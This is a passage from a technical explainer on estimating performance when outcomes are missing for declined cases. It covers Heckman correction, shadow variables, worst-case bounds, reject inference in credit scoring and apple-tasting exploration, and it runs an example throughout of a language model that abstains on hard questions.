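
| Assumed ρ | Share of all hard questions the model would get right | Counterfactual score |
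|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 71% |

A ρ of 0.3 gives the true answer, but the log contains no evidence for choosing it over the other values. The log records two facts about hard questions: how many the model answered and how many of those answers were right. The Heckman-type model has three unknowns, so all three rows fit the log perfectly.

With more features, the correction can produce an estimate of ρ, but the estimate may depend more on the assumption of normality than on the data. If the same features appear in W and X, the regression can distinguish the λ term from β′X only because λ is curved and β′X is linear. Over much of its range, λ is almost straight. As coverage rises from 2% to 16% to 50%, in nearly equal steps of c, λ falls from 2.37 to 1.53 to 0.80. This makes the two terms hard to separate, and a small departure from normality can change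 the estimate considerably. There is little reason to expect a model's unlogged confidence to be normally distributed, since it might, for instance, cluster near certainty.

### Varying the threshold or the reviewer

The correction is much more credible with an exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that affects whether the model answers a case but not how good the answer is. That variable is included in W but not X, so λ can vary among cases with the same X.

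A developer can create such a variable by setting the confidence threshold at random. Suppose each hard question is assigned either a strict or a lenient threshold. Under the strict one, the model answers 25% of the questions and gets 60% of those right. Under the lenient one, it answers 50% and gets 54% right. The fall from 60% to 54% shows how quickly accuracy declines as the model answers more. Extending that decline to full coverage under Heckman's assumptions gives an estimated accuracy of about 44% on all hard questions, close to the true 45%. The estimate is this accurate because the invented numbers fit a normal curve. But each point of sampling error in the 54% moves it by about two and a half points.

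The threshold has to apply to an answer the model has already formed. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" might change how a language model reasons, and therefore its answer, which would violate the restriction.

Human reviewers who differ in strictness can serve the same purpose if they receive cases at random and all decide whether to release the same model's answers. Several models that differ in strictness are less suitable, because each gives its own answers and the score depends on which model received the question. Such models do work when the outcome is a fact about the case, such as whether a borrower repays a loan.

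Chen, Li and Mao, whose work on selective labels uses several decision-makers in this way, ask when the method gives an exact answer without a normal curve. If Z identifies the decision-maker and Y is 1 for the outcome of interest, their formula for its probability among all cases with features X is

Cov(AY, Z | X) / Cov(A, Z | X)

With two thresholds, this is the change in the share of hard questions that the model answers correctly, divided by the change in the share that it answers. Moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one raises the share answered correctly from 15% to 27% and the share answered by 25 points, so the model's accuracy on the extra questions is 12 / 25 = 48%. This equals its accuracy on all hard questions only if the extra ones are typical. Here they aren't, because the model is less confident about the questions it still doesn't answer.

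Chen, Li and Mao prove that the formula is right exactly when the unrecorded features that determine how much a decision responds to strictness are uncorrelated with those that determine the outcome. This condition is met, for example, if every decision-maker uses the unrecorded information in the same additive way. They consider the condition too strong for many applications and derive bounds that don't need it.

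The bounds work by comparing decision-makers. Under the strict threshold, the model withheld its answers to 75% of the hard questions, so the share it would get right could be anywhere from 15% to 90%. Under the lenient threshold, the range is 27% to 77%. Random assignment makes the two sets of questions alike, so the true share must lie in both ranges. An analyst therefore takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, which may come from different decision-makers. Here both come from the lenient threshold, and the counterfactual score over all questions lies between 68% and 88%.

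They tested both versions on 10,459 approved home loans, for which they knew every outcome. They simulated ten loan officers, hid the outcomes of the loans the officers turned down, and trained classifiers on the rest. Weighting on the recorded features did about as well as ignoring the selection. Training against the worst case within the bounds did better, and its advantage grew as the unrecorded feature gained influence. It also beat training on the exact formula, even in simulations where the formula's condition held. They suggest this is because the formula requires estimating a ratio, which is often difficult, while the bounds need only conditional averages and tend to be more stable. Because the officers and the unrecorded feature were artificial, the test shows that the method works when its assumptions about decision-makers hold, but not how often real decision-makers meet them.

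### Shadow variables

Another approach uses a shadow variable, which has nearly the opposite property. It predicts the score but has no further influence on whether the score is visible, once we know the score and the recorded features. If F is the shadow variable and R marks visible scores, F must be independent of R given Y and X.

User ratings provide a simple example. Suppose users rate 100 of 1,000 conversations, 50 as good and 50 as bad, and a language model reads all 1,000 transcripts and judges whether each user's problem was solved. It judges "solved" in 80% of the conversations that users rated good and 20% of those they rated bad. Among the 900 unrated conversations, it judges "solved" in 62%. If its judgments are related to users' opinions in the same way whether or not the user left a rating, the share g of good conversations among the unrated ones satisfies

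0.8g + 0.2(1 − g) = 0.62

so g is 70%, even though only half the visible ratings are good. The language model's judgments can be biased or noisy. They only have to be biased and noisy in the same way for raters and non-raters.

The shadow variable has to be informative. In this example, a one-point error in the 62% changes g by less than two points. If the language model judged 52% of good conversations and 48% of bad ones "solved", a one-point error would change g by 25 points.

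In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) relax the requirement further. A yes-or-no judgment can't determine the shares of five ratings, but it rules out some combinations of them, and linear programming finds the lowest and highest average rating among those that remain. They tried this on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which independent annotators had rated from 1 to 5. They had language models play customers and estimate how likely each customer was to leave a rating, then hid ratings accordingly. Without a shadow variable, the range of possible average ratings was 2.05 points wide. Using one narrowed the range to 0.23 points on average, and the midpoint of the narrower range was closer to the truth than Heckman's correction or the other standard estimates they tried.

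The prompts that best combined information with validity asked a neutral auditor a factual question, such as whether the customer's problem was resolved. Prompts that imitated the individual customer were more likely to pick up traits that also affect who leaves a rating. But the simulated customers left ratings unusually often. A range of 2.05 on a five-point scale implies that they rated about half the dialogues. At the 0.6% response rate that Nam and colleagues found, the range without a shadow variable would be 3.98 points out of a possible 4, and there would be only a handful of ratings for estimating how the language model's judgments relate to customers' opinions.

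This method suits unrated answers much better than abstentions, because someone can still judge the transcript of an unrated conversation. When a model abstains, there is no answer to judge, so an evaluator would have to base the shadow variable on the question, using, for example, how often other models get it right. But the abstaining model is probably also more confident on questions that other models usually get right. It would then answer those questions more often than others, even among questions that it would get right, which would make the shadow variable invalid.

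Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, shows that lenders face a general form of this difficulty. He reanalysed data that he and two colleagues had used in 2013, from a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The earlier study corrected for the missing outcomes using the number of months an applicant had lived at the current address as a shadow variable. This variable had almost no relation to default, though it had seemed a sensible choice because it had the least significant effect on acceptance of all the recorded characteristics. Its contribution to predicting default was 0.33 on a scale where the usual standard for a useful variable is 10.

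The original study estimated that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of acceptance were about 939 times as high for those who would repay as for those who would not. Bücker finds that the 95% range for this ratio runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, or from barely selective to almost perfectly selective. He cautions that he has not established that the range is as reliable as the 95% label implies. He concludes that the data don't identify how strongly the bank's decisions depended on unrecorded information about repayment, which is what the correction was meant to correct for.

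A different choice of shadow variable would not have helped. Of the 13 characteristics in the bank's scorecard, the four that might have been valid scored at most 3.0 for relevance, below the standard of 10. Only the credit-bureau score passed that standard, but it was also one of the strongest influences on acceptance. Bücker found the same pattern in 1.8 million applications to Lending Club, an American online lender, where the credit score influenced the funding decision about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

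He proves that this was to be expected. A lender that builds the best scorecard it can for predicting default will use any characteristic that improves the prediction. The characteristic then affects acceptance, which disqualifies it as a shadow variable. A characteristic that the scorecard ignores is valid, but the scorecard ignores it because it doesn't help the scorecard predict default. In his calculations, a characteristic became usable only when the scorecard couldn't represent any part of its effect on the outcome. For instance, a scorecard that only adds up linear terms may miss an effect that depends on the square of some quantity.

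An abstaining model resembles such a lender when it abstains according to its best estimate of whether it will be right. It is worse for the evaluator in one respect, because a large neural network can represent far more than a linear scorecard and is likely to overlook less. The most promising place to look is where the model's purpose differs from the evaluator's. For example, a model may abstain to avoid factual errors, while the evaluator wants to know whether users were satisfied.

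### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who can't defend any of these assumptions can still determine what the log rules out. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski and recommends starting with no assumptions about why data are missing, because the resulting conclusions are the most credible.

In the running example, the result is a range of 63% to 93%, the same range that Khan and colleagues' method gives before any limit is placed on how fast accuracy changes. The questions the model answered contribute 63 percentage points, and those it abstained on contribute between 0 and 30. The width of the range therefore equals the abstention rate, and more data of the same kind would not narrow it.

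These bounds are almost useless for user ratings. If the developer has ratings for 0.42% of questions, the bounds on the share of good outcomes are 99.6 percentage points apart.

The range for the running example narrows considerably if we assume that the model would do no better on the hard questions it withheld than on the hard ones it answered. It would then get at most 60% of the 300 withheld questions right, so the upper limit falls to 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 81%, which equals the earlier reweighted estimate. The true score of 75% lies inside the new range of 63% to 81%. This assumption is weaker than missing at random, which requires equal accuracy on the two groups.

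The assumption that withheld questions are harder than answered ones could still be wrong. If a developer trains a model to decline all medical questions, including many it would answer well, the withheld questions could be the easier ones. The assumption is more plausible when the model abstains because of low confidence and its confidence is known to predict its accuracy.

An evaluator can raise the lower limit in a similar way, by assuming that the model would do at least as well as guessing on the withheld questions. If every question has four options, the model would get at least 25% of them right, and the range becomes 70.5% to 81%. This assumption can fail, because a model can score below chance on questions designed to mislead.

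*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) turns such assumptions into a general method. The analyst limits how much the outcome rate can differ between selected and unselected cases with the same recorded features, and the method calculates the best and worst performance consistent with those limits. The limits can come from differences in strictness between decision-makers or from a related outcome that is always visible, such as whether a rejected loan applicant defaulted on another credit product.

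Suppose, in the running example, that accuracy on the withheld hard questions is no higher than accuracy on the answered ones and at most 20 points lower. It then lies between 40% and 60%, and the counterfactual score lies between 75% and 81%. This range is reliable only if the assumption is correct. The true score is at the lower end, and a limit of 15 points would have given a narrower range that excluded it.

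Rambachan and colleagues also calculate how strong the unrecorded influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. They applied this to personal-loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unrecorded causes suggested that a credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They report a "breakdown" level of unrecorded influence at which this difference could vanish, and leave readers to judge whether that much influence is realistic.

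An evaluator can use the same calculation to choose between models. Suppose a rival model answers all 1,000 questions and gets 70% right. The abstaining model's worst-case range of 63% to 93% includes 70%, so the range alone doesn't show which model is better. The abstaining model would fall behind only if it got fewer than 23% of the withheld questions right, which is 37 points below its accuracy on the hard questions it answered. An evaluator may doubt that the gap is that large and choose the abstaining model without knowing its overall score.

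### A precise estimate or a wide range

Heckman's correction uses the same log as the worst-case bounds but returns a single number, which makes it look far more informative. Its standard error covers only sampling error and assumes that the model of selection is right. In the running example, an analyst who assumed a correlation of 0.5 would report 71%, which is four points too low, and more data would make that figure look more certain without correcting it.

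The bounds have the opposite fault, because they can be too wide to be useful, especially for models that abstain often. An evaluator who must choose a model needs more than a range. Someone will pick a number from it, perhaps the midpoint, though there is no particular reason to think the midpoint is right. In the running example, the midpoint of the worst-case range is 78%, which is three percentage points too high.

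Sometimes a range is enough for a decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies whether an existing algorithm could be replaced by one that is more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair. When the visible outcomes rule out the possibility that the existing algorithm is already among the best available, the paper constructs a single replacement that is better whatever the missing outcomes are. This result applies to particular measures of accuracy and fairness, and the method is inconclusive when the visible outcomes do not rule out that possibility.

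Bücker's reanalysis shows that mildly relaxing the missing-at-random assumption can change the results considerably. He used the bank's 5,908 applications from existing customers and examined nine scorecard coefficients that were statistically significant among accepted applicants. He had no usable shadow variable, so he assumed that a good applicant was at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same recorded characteristics. After allowing for sampling error, only the coefficient for the worst class of credit-bureau rating kept a definite sign. Three of the others had already lost theirs under missing at random, only because he was estimating them for all applicants rather than just those the bank had accepted.

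A precise estimate is therefore easiest to defend when the developer controls the selection and has varied the threshold at random, because the exclusion restriction then follows from the design. Even then, the estimate is an extrapolation for questions on which the model abstains at every threshold. If the developer has only an ordinary log, it is easier to defend a range that is narrowed by adding one assumption at a time, because a reader who rejects an assumption can use the wider range obtained before it was added.

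## Assigning outcomes to the cases that were declined

A range of possible scores is enough for some decisions, but a lender fitting a new credit model needs an outcome for every applicant it trains on. It knows how accepted applicants repaid but has only the application forms of those it refused. Reject inference fills in the missing outcomes. Credit modellers have disagreed about it for decades, and *Reject Inference* (2025) describes them as still divided between those who attribute any benefit to chance and those who expect a moderate improvement.

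### Why lenders keep refused applications

The new model will score everyone who applies, and refused applicants tend to differ from accepted ones. At the online lender Lending Club in 2018, the average FICO score, a widely used American credit rating, was 702 among approved applicants and 632 among refused ones, according to *RMT-Net* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022). A lender that trains only on accepted applicants discards everything it knows about the refused applicants. FICO's *New technique for reject inference enables better, easier reconstruction* presents reject inference as the way to free a model from the bias in a lender's past decisions.

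Liu and colleagues add that a refusal is informative about the applicant's risk of default. They argue that if refused applicants were no riskier than accepted ones, the lender's selection would be worthless and the lender would lose a great deal of money, so refusal and default must be correlated. Their neural network learns to predict both, and it relies more on what it has learned about refusals when the lender is likely to refuse an applicant. But the correlation could come entirely from recorded features such as the credit score, so it doesn't show that a refused applicant is riskier than an accepted one with the same record.

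Some people without a repayment record aren't bad risks. *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) mentions approved applicants who take a better offer elsewhere. It also mentions the reverse case, in which an employee overrides a refusal after seeing proof that the client is reliable.

### Labels from the lender's own model

The crudest method labels every refused applicant a defaulter. In extrapolation, the lender instead fits a model to the accepted applicants, uses it to assign each refused applicant the more likely outcome, and then fits a new model to everyone. This assumes that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that features predict repayment in the same way for refused applicants as for accepted ones.

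In the running example, these two rules give the opposite ends of the worst-case range. Labelling all 300 withheld answers wrong gives a counterfactual score of 63%. Extrapolation labels them all as right, because the model was right on 60% of the hard questions it answered, and this gives a score of 93%. Lenders have the same problem. Few borrowers default, so the likelier outcome for most refused applicants is repayment. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that assigning each case its likelier outcome pushes the new model's probabilities towards 0 and 1. The error remains however large the sample is, even when outcomes are missing at random.

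Fuzzy labels avoid the rounding. An applicant with a 70% predicted chance of repaying enters the new training data twice, as a repayer with weight 0.7 and as a defaulter with weight 0.3. In the running example, each withheld answer counts as 0.6 right and 0.4 wrong, which adds 180 right answers and again gives an overall accuracy of 81%. Accuracy on all 400 hard questions is then (60 + 180) / 400 = 60%, the same rate used to set the labels.

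This is no accident. Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that refitting a logistic regression on fuzzy labels returns the model fitted to accepted applicants alone, whatever the lender's reasons for refusing the others. Harris (2024), in *When Does "Cloning" Work for Reject Inference?*, explains why. If p is the old model's prediction for a refused applicant and q is the new model's, that applicant adds the following to the loss that training minimises:

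−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

This is smallest when q = p, so repeating the old model's predictions gives the lowest possible loss on the refused applicants. The old model already has the lowest possible loss on the accepted applicants, so it also minimises the total loss.

This circularity can be hard to see in some procedures. Crédit Agricole's consumer-finance arm had an in-house method called Twins, which builds one model of repayment and another of the bank's own financing decisions, then feeds both scores into a third model. Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that Twins, too, gives the same model as training on accepted applicants alone, because both scores are weighted sums of the same features.

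Critics of reject inference base their case on this circularity. Tom (2023) writes in *Reject Inference Fallacies* that inferring outcomes with a model built on approved applicants "provides no new information". Harris notes that a neural network or a tree-based model may still change when the lender refits it, because training such models finds only an approximate minimum. The change might even be useful, but it isn't evidence about who would have repaid. Testing is also circular when a lender scores its new model against outcomes it assigned itself, because this compares the new model with the old one. Ehrhardt and colleagues call such performance figures deceptive.

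### Adding an assumption

Augmentation leaves the refused applicants unlabelled and reweights the accepted ones. The lender sorts all applicants into bands by score and applies inverse propensity weighting with the band as the recorded feature. The method therefore requires outcomes to be missing at random and overlap to hold. Ehrhardt and colleagues object that overlap fails because lenders never finance some kinds of applicant, such as people without a job.

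Parcelling drops the assumption that refused applicants behave like accepted ones with the same score. In each score band, the lender multiplies the default rate among accepted applicants by a factor and assigns the result to the refused applicants. Szepannek (2020), in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, explains why the factor is usually above 1 and rises with risk. If a lender accepted someone with a poor score, it may have had a good reason that the score didn't reflect, and it probably had no such reason to accept the applicants it refused at that score.

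Suppose a lender has 1,500 applications and has accepted 900 of them:

| Score band | Accepted | Default rate among accepted | Refused | Factor | Default rate assigned to refused | Defaults assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 500 | 4% | 100 | 1.25 | 5% | 5 |
| Medium risk | 300 | 10% | 200 | 1.5 | 15% | 30 |
| High risk | 100 | 20% | 300 | 2 | 40% | 120 |

The lender randomly labels 5, 30 and 120 of the refused applicants in the three bands as defaulters and the rest as repayers, then fits the new model to all 1,500 applicants. These 155 assigned defaults and the 70 among accepted applicants total 225, or 15%. In the high-risk band, the new model learns a default rate of 35%, compared with 20% among the accepted applicants alone.

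The result depends heavily on the factors. If all three were 1, the overall default rate would be 10.3%. With 1.15 in every band, which Ehrhardt and colleagues describe as common in-house practice, it would be 11.1%. They add that a lender can neither estimate the factor from its data nor test it. Bücker could not determine the same quantity, expressed as a ratio of odds instead of rates, from the German bank's data. In the running example, the correct factor is 1.5. Multiplying the 40% error rate on answered hard questions by 1.5 gives 60% on withheld ones, and so the true score of 75%.

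Lenders still use parcelling. *Driving Financial Inclusion Through Advanced Scoring with Alternative Data* (2025) reports that a version of it was crucial to a model for subprime borrowers. An experienced credit officer may well have a reasonable idea of how much riskier refused applicants are. But the new information then comes from the officer's judgement. A lender should say so and show how the results change when it uses other factors.

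Self-learning adds labels gradually. The lender fits a model to the accepted applicants, scores the refused ones, labels only those with the most extreme predictions, adds them to the training data and repeats. The standard version assumes that accepted and refused applicants come from the same population, which is false whenever a lender selects by score. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas et al., 2019) points out that the first model is least reliable on the applicants it has to label, and that each later round trains on the previous round's mistakes.

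To limit the damage, they drop the refused applicants who least resemble the accepted ones, and also those who resemble them most and would add little. They assign labels with a simple logistic regression, because its probabilities are better calibrated, and fit the final model with a more powerful method. They also label a larger share of applicants as defaulters than as repayers, which is another form of the parcelling assumption. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) similarly combines confident predictions with a check for outliers. These filters make the labels more reliable, but they also exclude the applicants the lender knows least about.

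Generative models instead use refused applicants to help describe how the features arise. A simple model might assume that repayers' incomes follow one bell curve and defaulters' incomes another. Refused applicants' incomes then help to locate the two curves, even though nobody knows which curve each applicant belongs to. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2019) presents a neural-network version. For each refused applicant, training averages over default and repayment, weighting each by its current estimated probability.

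The fuzzy-label proof does not apply to this method, because the assumed curves are also fitted to the refused applicants' features, which can change them. But if the curves have the wrong shape, the refused applicants will shift them to the wrong place. The training objective also doesn't account for why the lender refused anyone, so the method still assumes that outcomes are missing at random. Ehrhardt and colleagues nevertheless consider generative models probably the most promising kind of reject inference.

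### Outside information

Some labels come from outside the lender's model, most directly from a credit bureau, whose records may show how a refused applicant repaid a loan from another lender. Ehrhardt and colleagues say this information is unavailable in France, and they advise lenders without significant information of this kind to train on financed loans alone. Elsewhere, a small lender may be unable to afford it. The records are also selective, because an applicant whom every lender refused has no loan to report. The loans that do appear may have had different terms from the one that was refused.

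A lender may also hold information that it can't use in its final model. Harris observes that law and policy restrict the features a credit model may use, and that the restrictions may be looser for a model that only labels past applicants. The final model can then learn something from the refused applicants, because their labels contain information that its own features lack.

Expert decisions are a third source of labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose hotline study showed a model failing on dismissed calls, propose using the staff's agreement as a label. They fit a model of the staff's decisions. Where the estimated chance of an investigation is below 5%, they record the outcome the staff evidently expected, that the child would not later enter foster care. They leave other dismissed calls unlabelled, and weighting can correct for those. The method therefore supplies labels where overlap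 fails and weighting is impossible.

The method assumes that experts are right when they agree. In the partly artificial data, where this was true by construction, the model learned from the added labels that the dismissed calls were low-risk. In the real data, the added labels did not change overall performance.

Usually only one person assesses each case, so agreement between experts can't be observed directly. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) infer it by estimating how much each worker's past decisions influence a prediction of what staff would do. A confident prediction that rests on many workers' decisions suggests agreement, while one that rests on a single worker's may reflect that person's habit. They acknowledge that experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the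 observed data can't rule this out.

If a developer labels answers as wrong because the model always withholds them, the labels come from the same confidence estimates that caused the abstentions. The model's consistency therefore can't substitute for expert agreement.

### Grading a language model's withheld answers

It is easier to assign an outcome to a withheld answer than to a refused loan. A lender cannot observe how a borrower would have repaid a loan that it never made, but a developer can instruct a language model to write the answer it withheld, without showing it to the user, so that only the grade is missing.

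*SR-Fraud* (2026) uses proxy outcomes in a language-model system, though it labels payments rather than answers. It describes an agent framework that detects payment fraud and can also release payments that would otherwise be blocked. Payments from one risk level stand in for blocked payments at the next. These proxies selected the same family of release rules as the true labels did, with a slightly wider band, but according to the paper, they don't identify the outcome of any individual blocked payment.

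A second model's grade is the obvious proxy for whether a withheld answer was right. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of the 300 withheld answers in the running example, it passes 108 of the 120 right ones and 36 of the 180 wrong ones. Counting all 144 as right gives a counterfactual score of 77%, much closer to the truth than the 81% from reweighting. Training on those 144 answers is riskier, because a quarter of them are wrong.

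The developer can also correct for the grader's errors, using the same equation as for unrated conversations. The grader passed 48% of the withheld answers, so the share g that are right satisfies 0.9g + 0.2(1 − g) = 0.48. This gives g = 40%, and hence the true score of 75%. The developer can estimate the grader's two error rates from the answered hard questions, whose correctness it knows. But the grader may pass a larger share of the wrong answers among the withheld questions. If it passed 30% of them, the same calculation, still using 20%, would give 49% instead of 40%.

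A developer without a second model can sample ten answers to each question and treat the most common one as correct. This removes some mistakes caused by chance in sampling, but not those the model makes consistently, because all ten samples come from the same model. If the model has learned a wrong date, most of the samples may repeat it, and training on that answer could turn a justified "I don't know" into a confident error. Self-learning's rule of labelling only confident cases helps less here than in lending. A lender can decline an applicant because it confidently predicts default, and it can use that prediction as a label, but a model that abstains because it is unsure often has no confident answer to learn from.

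A stronger grader avoids the circularity only to the extent that it has information the first model lacks. A larger model trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. A grader that can run the code in an answer, or look up a date in a reliable source, does have such information. Human experts do too, and the developer needn't pay them to grade everything. If experts correctly graded a random 50 of the 300 withheld answers, the developer could estimate the counterfactual score to within about four percentage points and measure the automatic grader's error rates on the withheld answers.

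## Answering some withheld cases to obtain feedback

Each method so far relies on an assumption about the missing feedback, for example that withheld cases resemble answered ones or that a grader makes the same mistakes on both. A system can instead answer some of the cases on which it would normally abstain and record what happens. Researchers who study bandit feedback call this exploration. It requires no assumption about why the model abstains, provided that the system picks at random which withheld cases to answer.

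Suppose the model in the running example picks 30 of its 300 withheld questions at random and answers them. About 12 of the answers will be right. Each one represents ten withheld questions, so with exactly 12 right, the estimate is 630 + 120 right answers out of 1,000, or 75%, which is the true counterfactual score. The estimate will vary with which questions are picked. The standard error of the share right among 30 answers is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or 8.9 points. Withheld questions make up 30% of the total, so the standard error of the overall score is 0.3 × 8.9, or about 2.7 points.

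Exploration gives users about 18 wrong answers that they would not otherwise have received. It also gives 12 users a right answer in place of "I don't know", so the net effect depends on how the developer weighs the two. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, the total is −6. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the total is −78. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many answers, including about 72 wrong ones.

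If only an auditor sees the 30 answers, the estimate is just as precise and the 18 wrong ones harm nobody. When the auditor can establish the right answers independently, there is little reason to test withheld answers on users just to measure the score. But some outcomes exist only if somebody acts on the answer, such as whether a suggested repair fixes a customer's printer. Experts are also expensive, and a system that keeps learning needs constant feedback. Most of the research on exploration concerns systems that have to act to learn.

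### Apple tasting

The problem is usually called apple tasting, the name Helmbold, Littlestone and Long gave it in 2000. A learner sees apples one at a time and decides whether to eat each one. It learns whether an apple was good only if it eats it. Eating a bad apple and leaving a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out only about the first kind. Eating an apple corresponds to a model answering, and leaving one corresponds to abstaining.

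Apple-tasting feedback gives the learner less information than a contextual bandit problem, where the learner sees the features of a case, chooses an action and always observes that action's loss. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) shows that the difference matters little, because a learner can transform apple-tasting feedback so that any contextual bandit algorithm can use it, and the upper bound on its regret at most doubles. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule in hindsight.

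One way to do this is to measure every loss relative to leaving the apple. Leaving then always has a loss of 0, which can be calculated without feedback. Eating has a loss of 1 for a bad apple and −1 for a good one. Subtracting the same amount from both actions' losses doesn't change the comparison between any two rules, but it doubles the range of the losses and therefore the bound. Reversing the signs gives the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 from the earlier example of a ternary reward.

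Helmbold and colleagues suggested taking any ordinary learning method and randomly changing some of its decisions to leave an apple into decisions to eat it, less often as time passes. A cruder method eats every apple at first and then settles on a rule. Bechavod and colleagues note that over T cases this method should explore for about T^(2/3) of them, and that its regret is of the same order. For a million cases, both are about 10,000, ignoring constants. Algorithms that explore while using what they have learned can reduce regret to about √T, or 1,000.

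### How a greedy learner stays wrong

A greedy learner answers whenever its current estimate favours answering, and updates that estimate using the feedback it gets. Because it gets feedback only when it answers, it corrects only estimates that wrongly favour answering.

Suppose users start asking about a new topic on which the model would be right 55% of the time, and answering is worthwhile when accuracy is above 50%. There is a 31% chance that 12 or fewer of the first 25 answers would be right, in which case the greedy learner would estimate its accuracy at 48% or less and stop answering. It would then get no more outcomes on that topic to correct its estimate. If the true accuracy were 45% and the learner had begun with a lucky streak, it would keep answering and collecting outcomes until its estimate fell below 50%, and then stop.

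Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) prove in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that this can happen even when the greedy learner starts with a random sample of labelled cases. In their construction, a tenth of all cases share one set of features, and the other cases provide no information about this group. The group's true average outcome is above the cutoff for a positive decision, but by no more than the statistical error in the initial sample. With a constant probability, the initial estimate falls below the cutoff and the learner stops collecting outcomes for the group. The expected loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Jiang and colleagues say this could arise in a population with two subgroups whose features barely overlap, and that the learner may systematically disadvantage a minority.

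They compare two remedies. A passive learner accepts everything for an initial period, then chooses a rule and never updates it. It needs on the order of 1/ε³ rounds to bring its average loss down to ε, while their adaptive learner needs about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, the passive learner needs a million rounds and the adaptive learner 10,000, again ignoring constants.

The adaptive learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction. It accepts a case with features x if

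predicted outcome + ρ √(xᵀA⁻¹x) > cutoff

where A summarises the features of the cases whose outcomes it has seen, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. The square root is large when x is unlike those cases and shrinks as similar ones accumulate. In the example of the new topic, an estimate of 48% from 25 answers has a standard error of about 10 points. With a bonus of one standard error, the learner would treat the topic as if its accuracy were 58% and go on answering. The bonus shrinks with each answer, so a topic that really is below 50% eventually drops out.

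This method involves no randomness and makes its mistakes on cases where the decision is in doubt. It is therefore well suited to learning when to answer, but not to estimating the counterfactual score. Once the learner is confident that the model is bad at some kind of question, it stops answering such questions, so their propensity is zero and an evaluator has only old outcomes for them. Answering a random sample of all withheld cases leads to more mistakes but covers these questions as well as the doubtful ones.

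A greedy learner can also do well. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Sculley on email spam, where a simple greedy strategy beat the random flipping that Helmbold and colleagues had proposed. Theory shows that a greedy learner can get stuck, but doesn't show that it usually does. If the cases it accepts resemble the ones it rejects, it can use what it learns from the accepted cases to correct a mistaken rejection. The risk of getting stuck is greatest for a kind of case that has little in common with the rest.

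### Fixed thresholds and random decisions

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem in lending. The lender gains 1 − c from a repaid loan and loses c on a default, so it should lend when the chance of repayment is above c. A fixed threshold would be the best rule if the lender knew every applicant's chance of repaying. But it has to learn those chances from the loans it makes, and with a fixed threshold it never sees whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid.

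They simulated a new bank using American data on FICO scores. The bank breaks even if borrowers repay 70% of its loans. It starts with a cautious score threshold, collects repayment data, fits a logistic regression and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. For each starting threshold, they sampled 10,000 scores so that a shortage of data would not explain the result. Starting thresholds of 650 or more led to essentially useless lending rules, while more lenient ones could lead to nearly optimal rules.

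Kilbertus and colleagues argue that starting with a lenient threshold is not enough, because any threshold leaves some applicants whose repayment the bank can never observe. They prove that a sequence of threshold rules can fail to reach the best rule however long it continues. Suppose the first rule is too strict, and the bank uses a learning method that changes the rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If every borrower repays, the data contain no errors, so the bank keeps the rule and continues to turn away applicants who would have repaid.

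The same thing could happen to a very cautious language model. A model that answers only when its confidence is high may get every answer right, and training on those answers does not encourage it to answer anything else.

Their remedy is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. They prove that data from any such policy are enough, in principle, to learn the best rule. The policy need not decide every application by coin toss, which they say would be unacceptable or unethical in many settings. A non-random procedure, such as approving every n-th application, would also work. They suggest always lending when the evidence for repayment is strong enough and randomising only for other applicants, since refusing people whom the model expects to repay would be wasteful.

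Even with this guarantee, learning may be slow, because very small propensities make the weighted estimates unstable. Exploration also causes harm immediately but brings its benefit later, so a developer who expects to replace a model in three months has less to gain from it than one who will run the model for years. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) supports exploring policies in one version of the problem but reaches a sharply different result when the decision-maker discounts future rewards.

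### Choosing which cases to try first

In ordinary apple tasting, the environment sets the order of the cases. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner receives all n cases at the start and chooses their order. This learner is more like a developer with a backlog of withheld questions than an assistant with a user waiting.

The order in which the learner answers withheld cases can greatly affect how many mistakes it makes. Suppose the model is right on every question above some level of confidence and wrong on every question below it, but the developer doesn't know that level. A learner that starts with the most confident answer, works downwards and stops at the first wrong one makes only one mistake, however many cases were withheld.

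Devale and colleagues prove that if some rule in the learner's class fits the data perfectly, the number of mistakes has only four possible growth rates. It can stay constant (as in this example), grow without limit but no faster than log n, grow roughly as √n, or grow in proportion to n. The ordinary version has three possible rates, with none between constant and √n.

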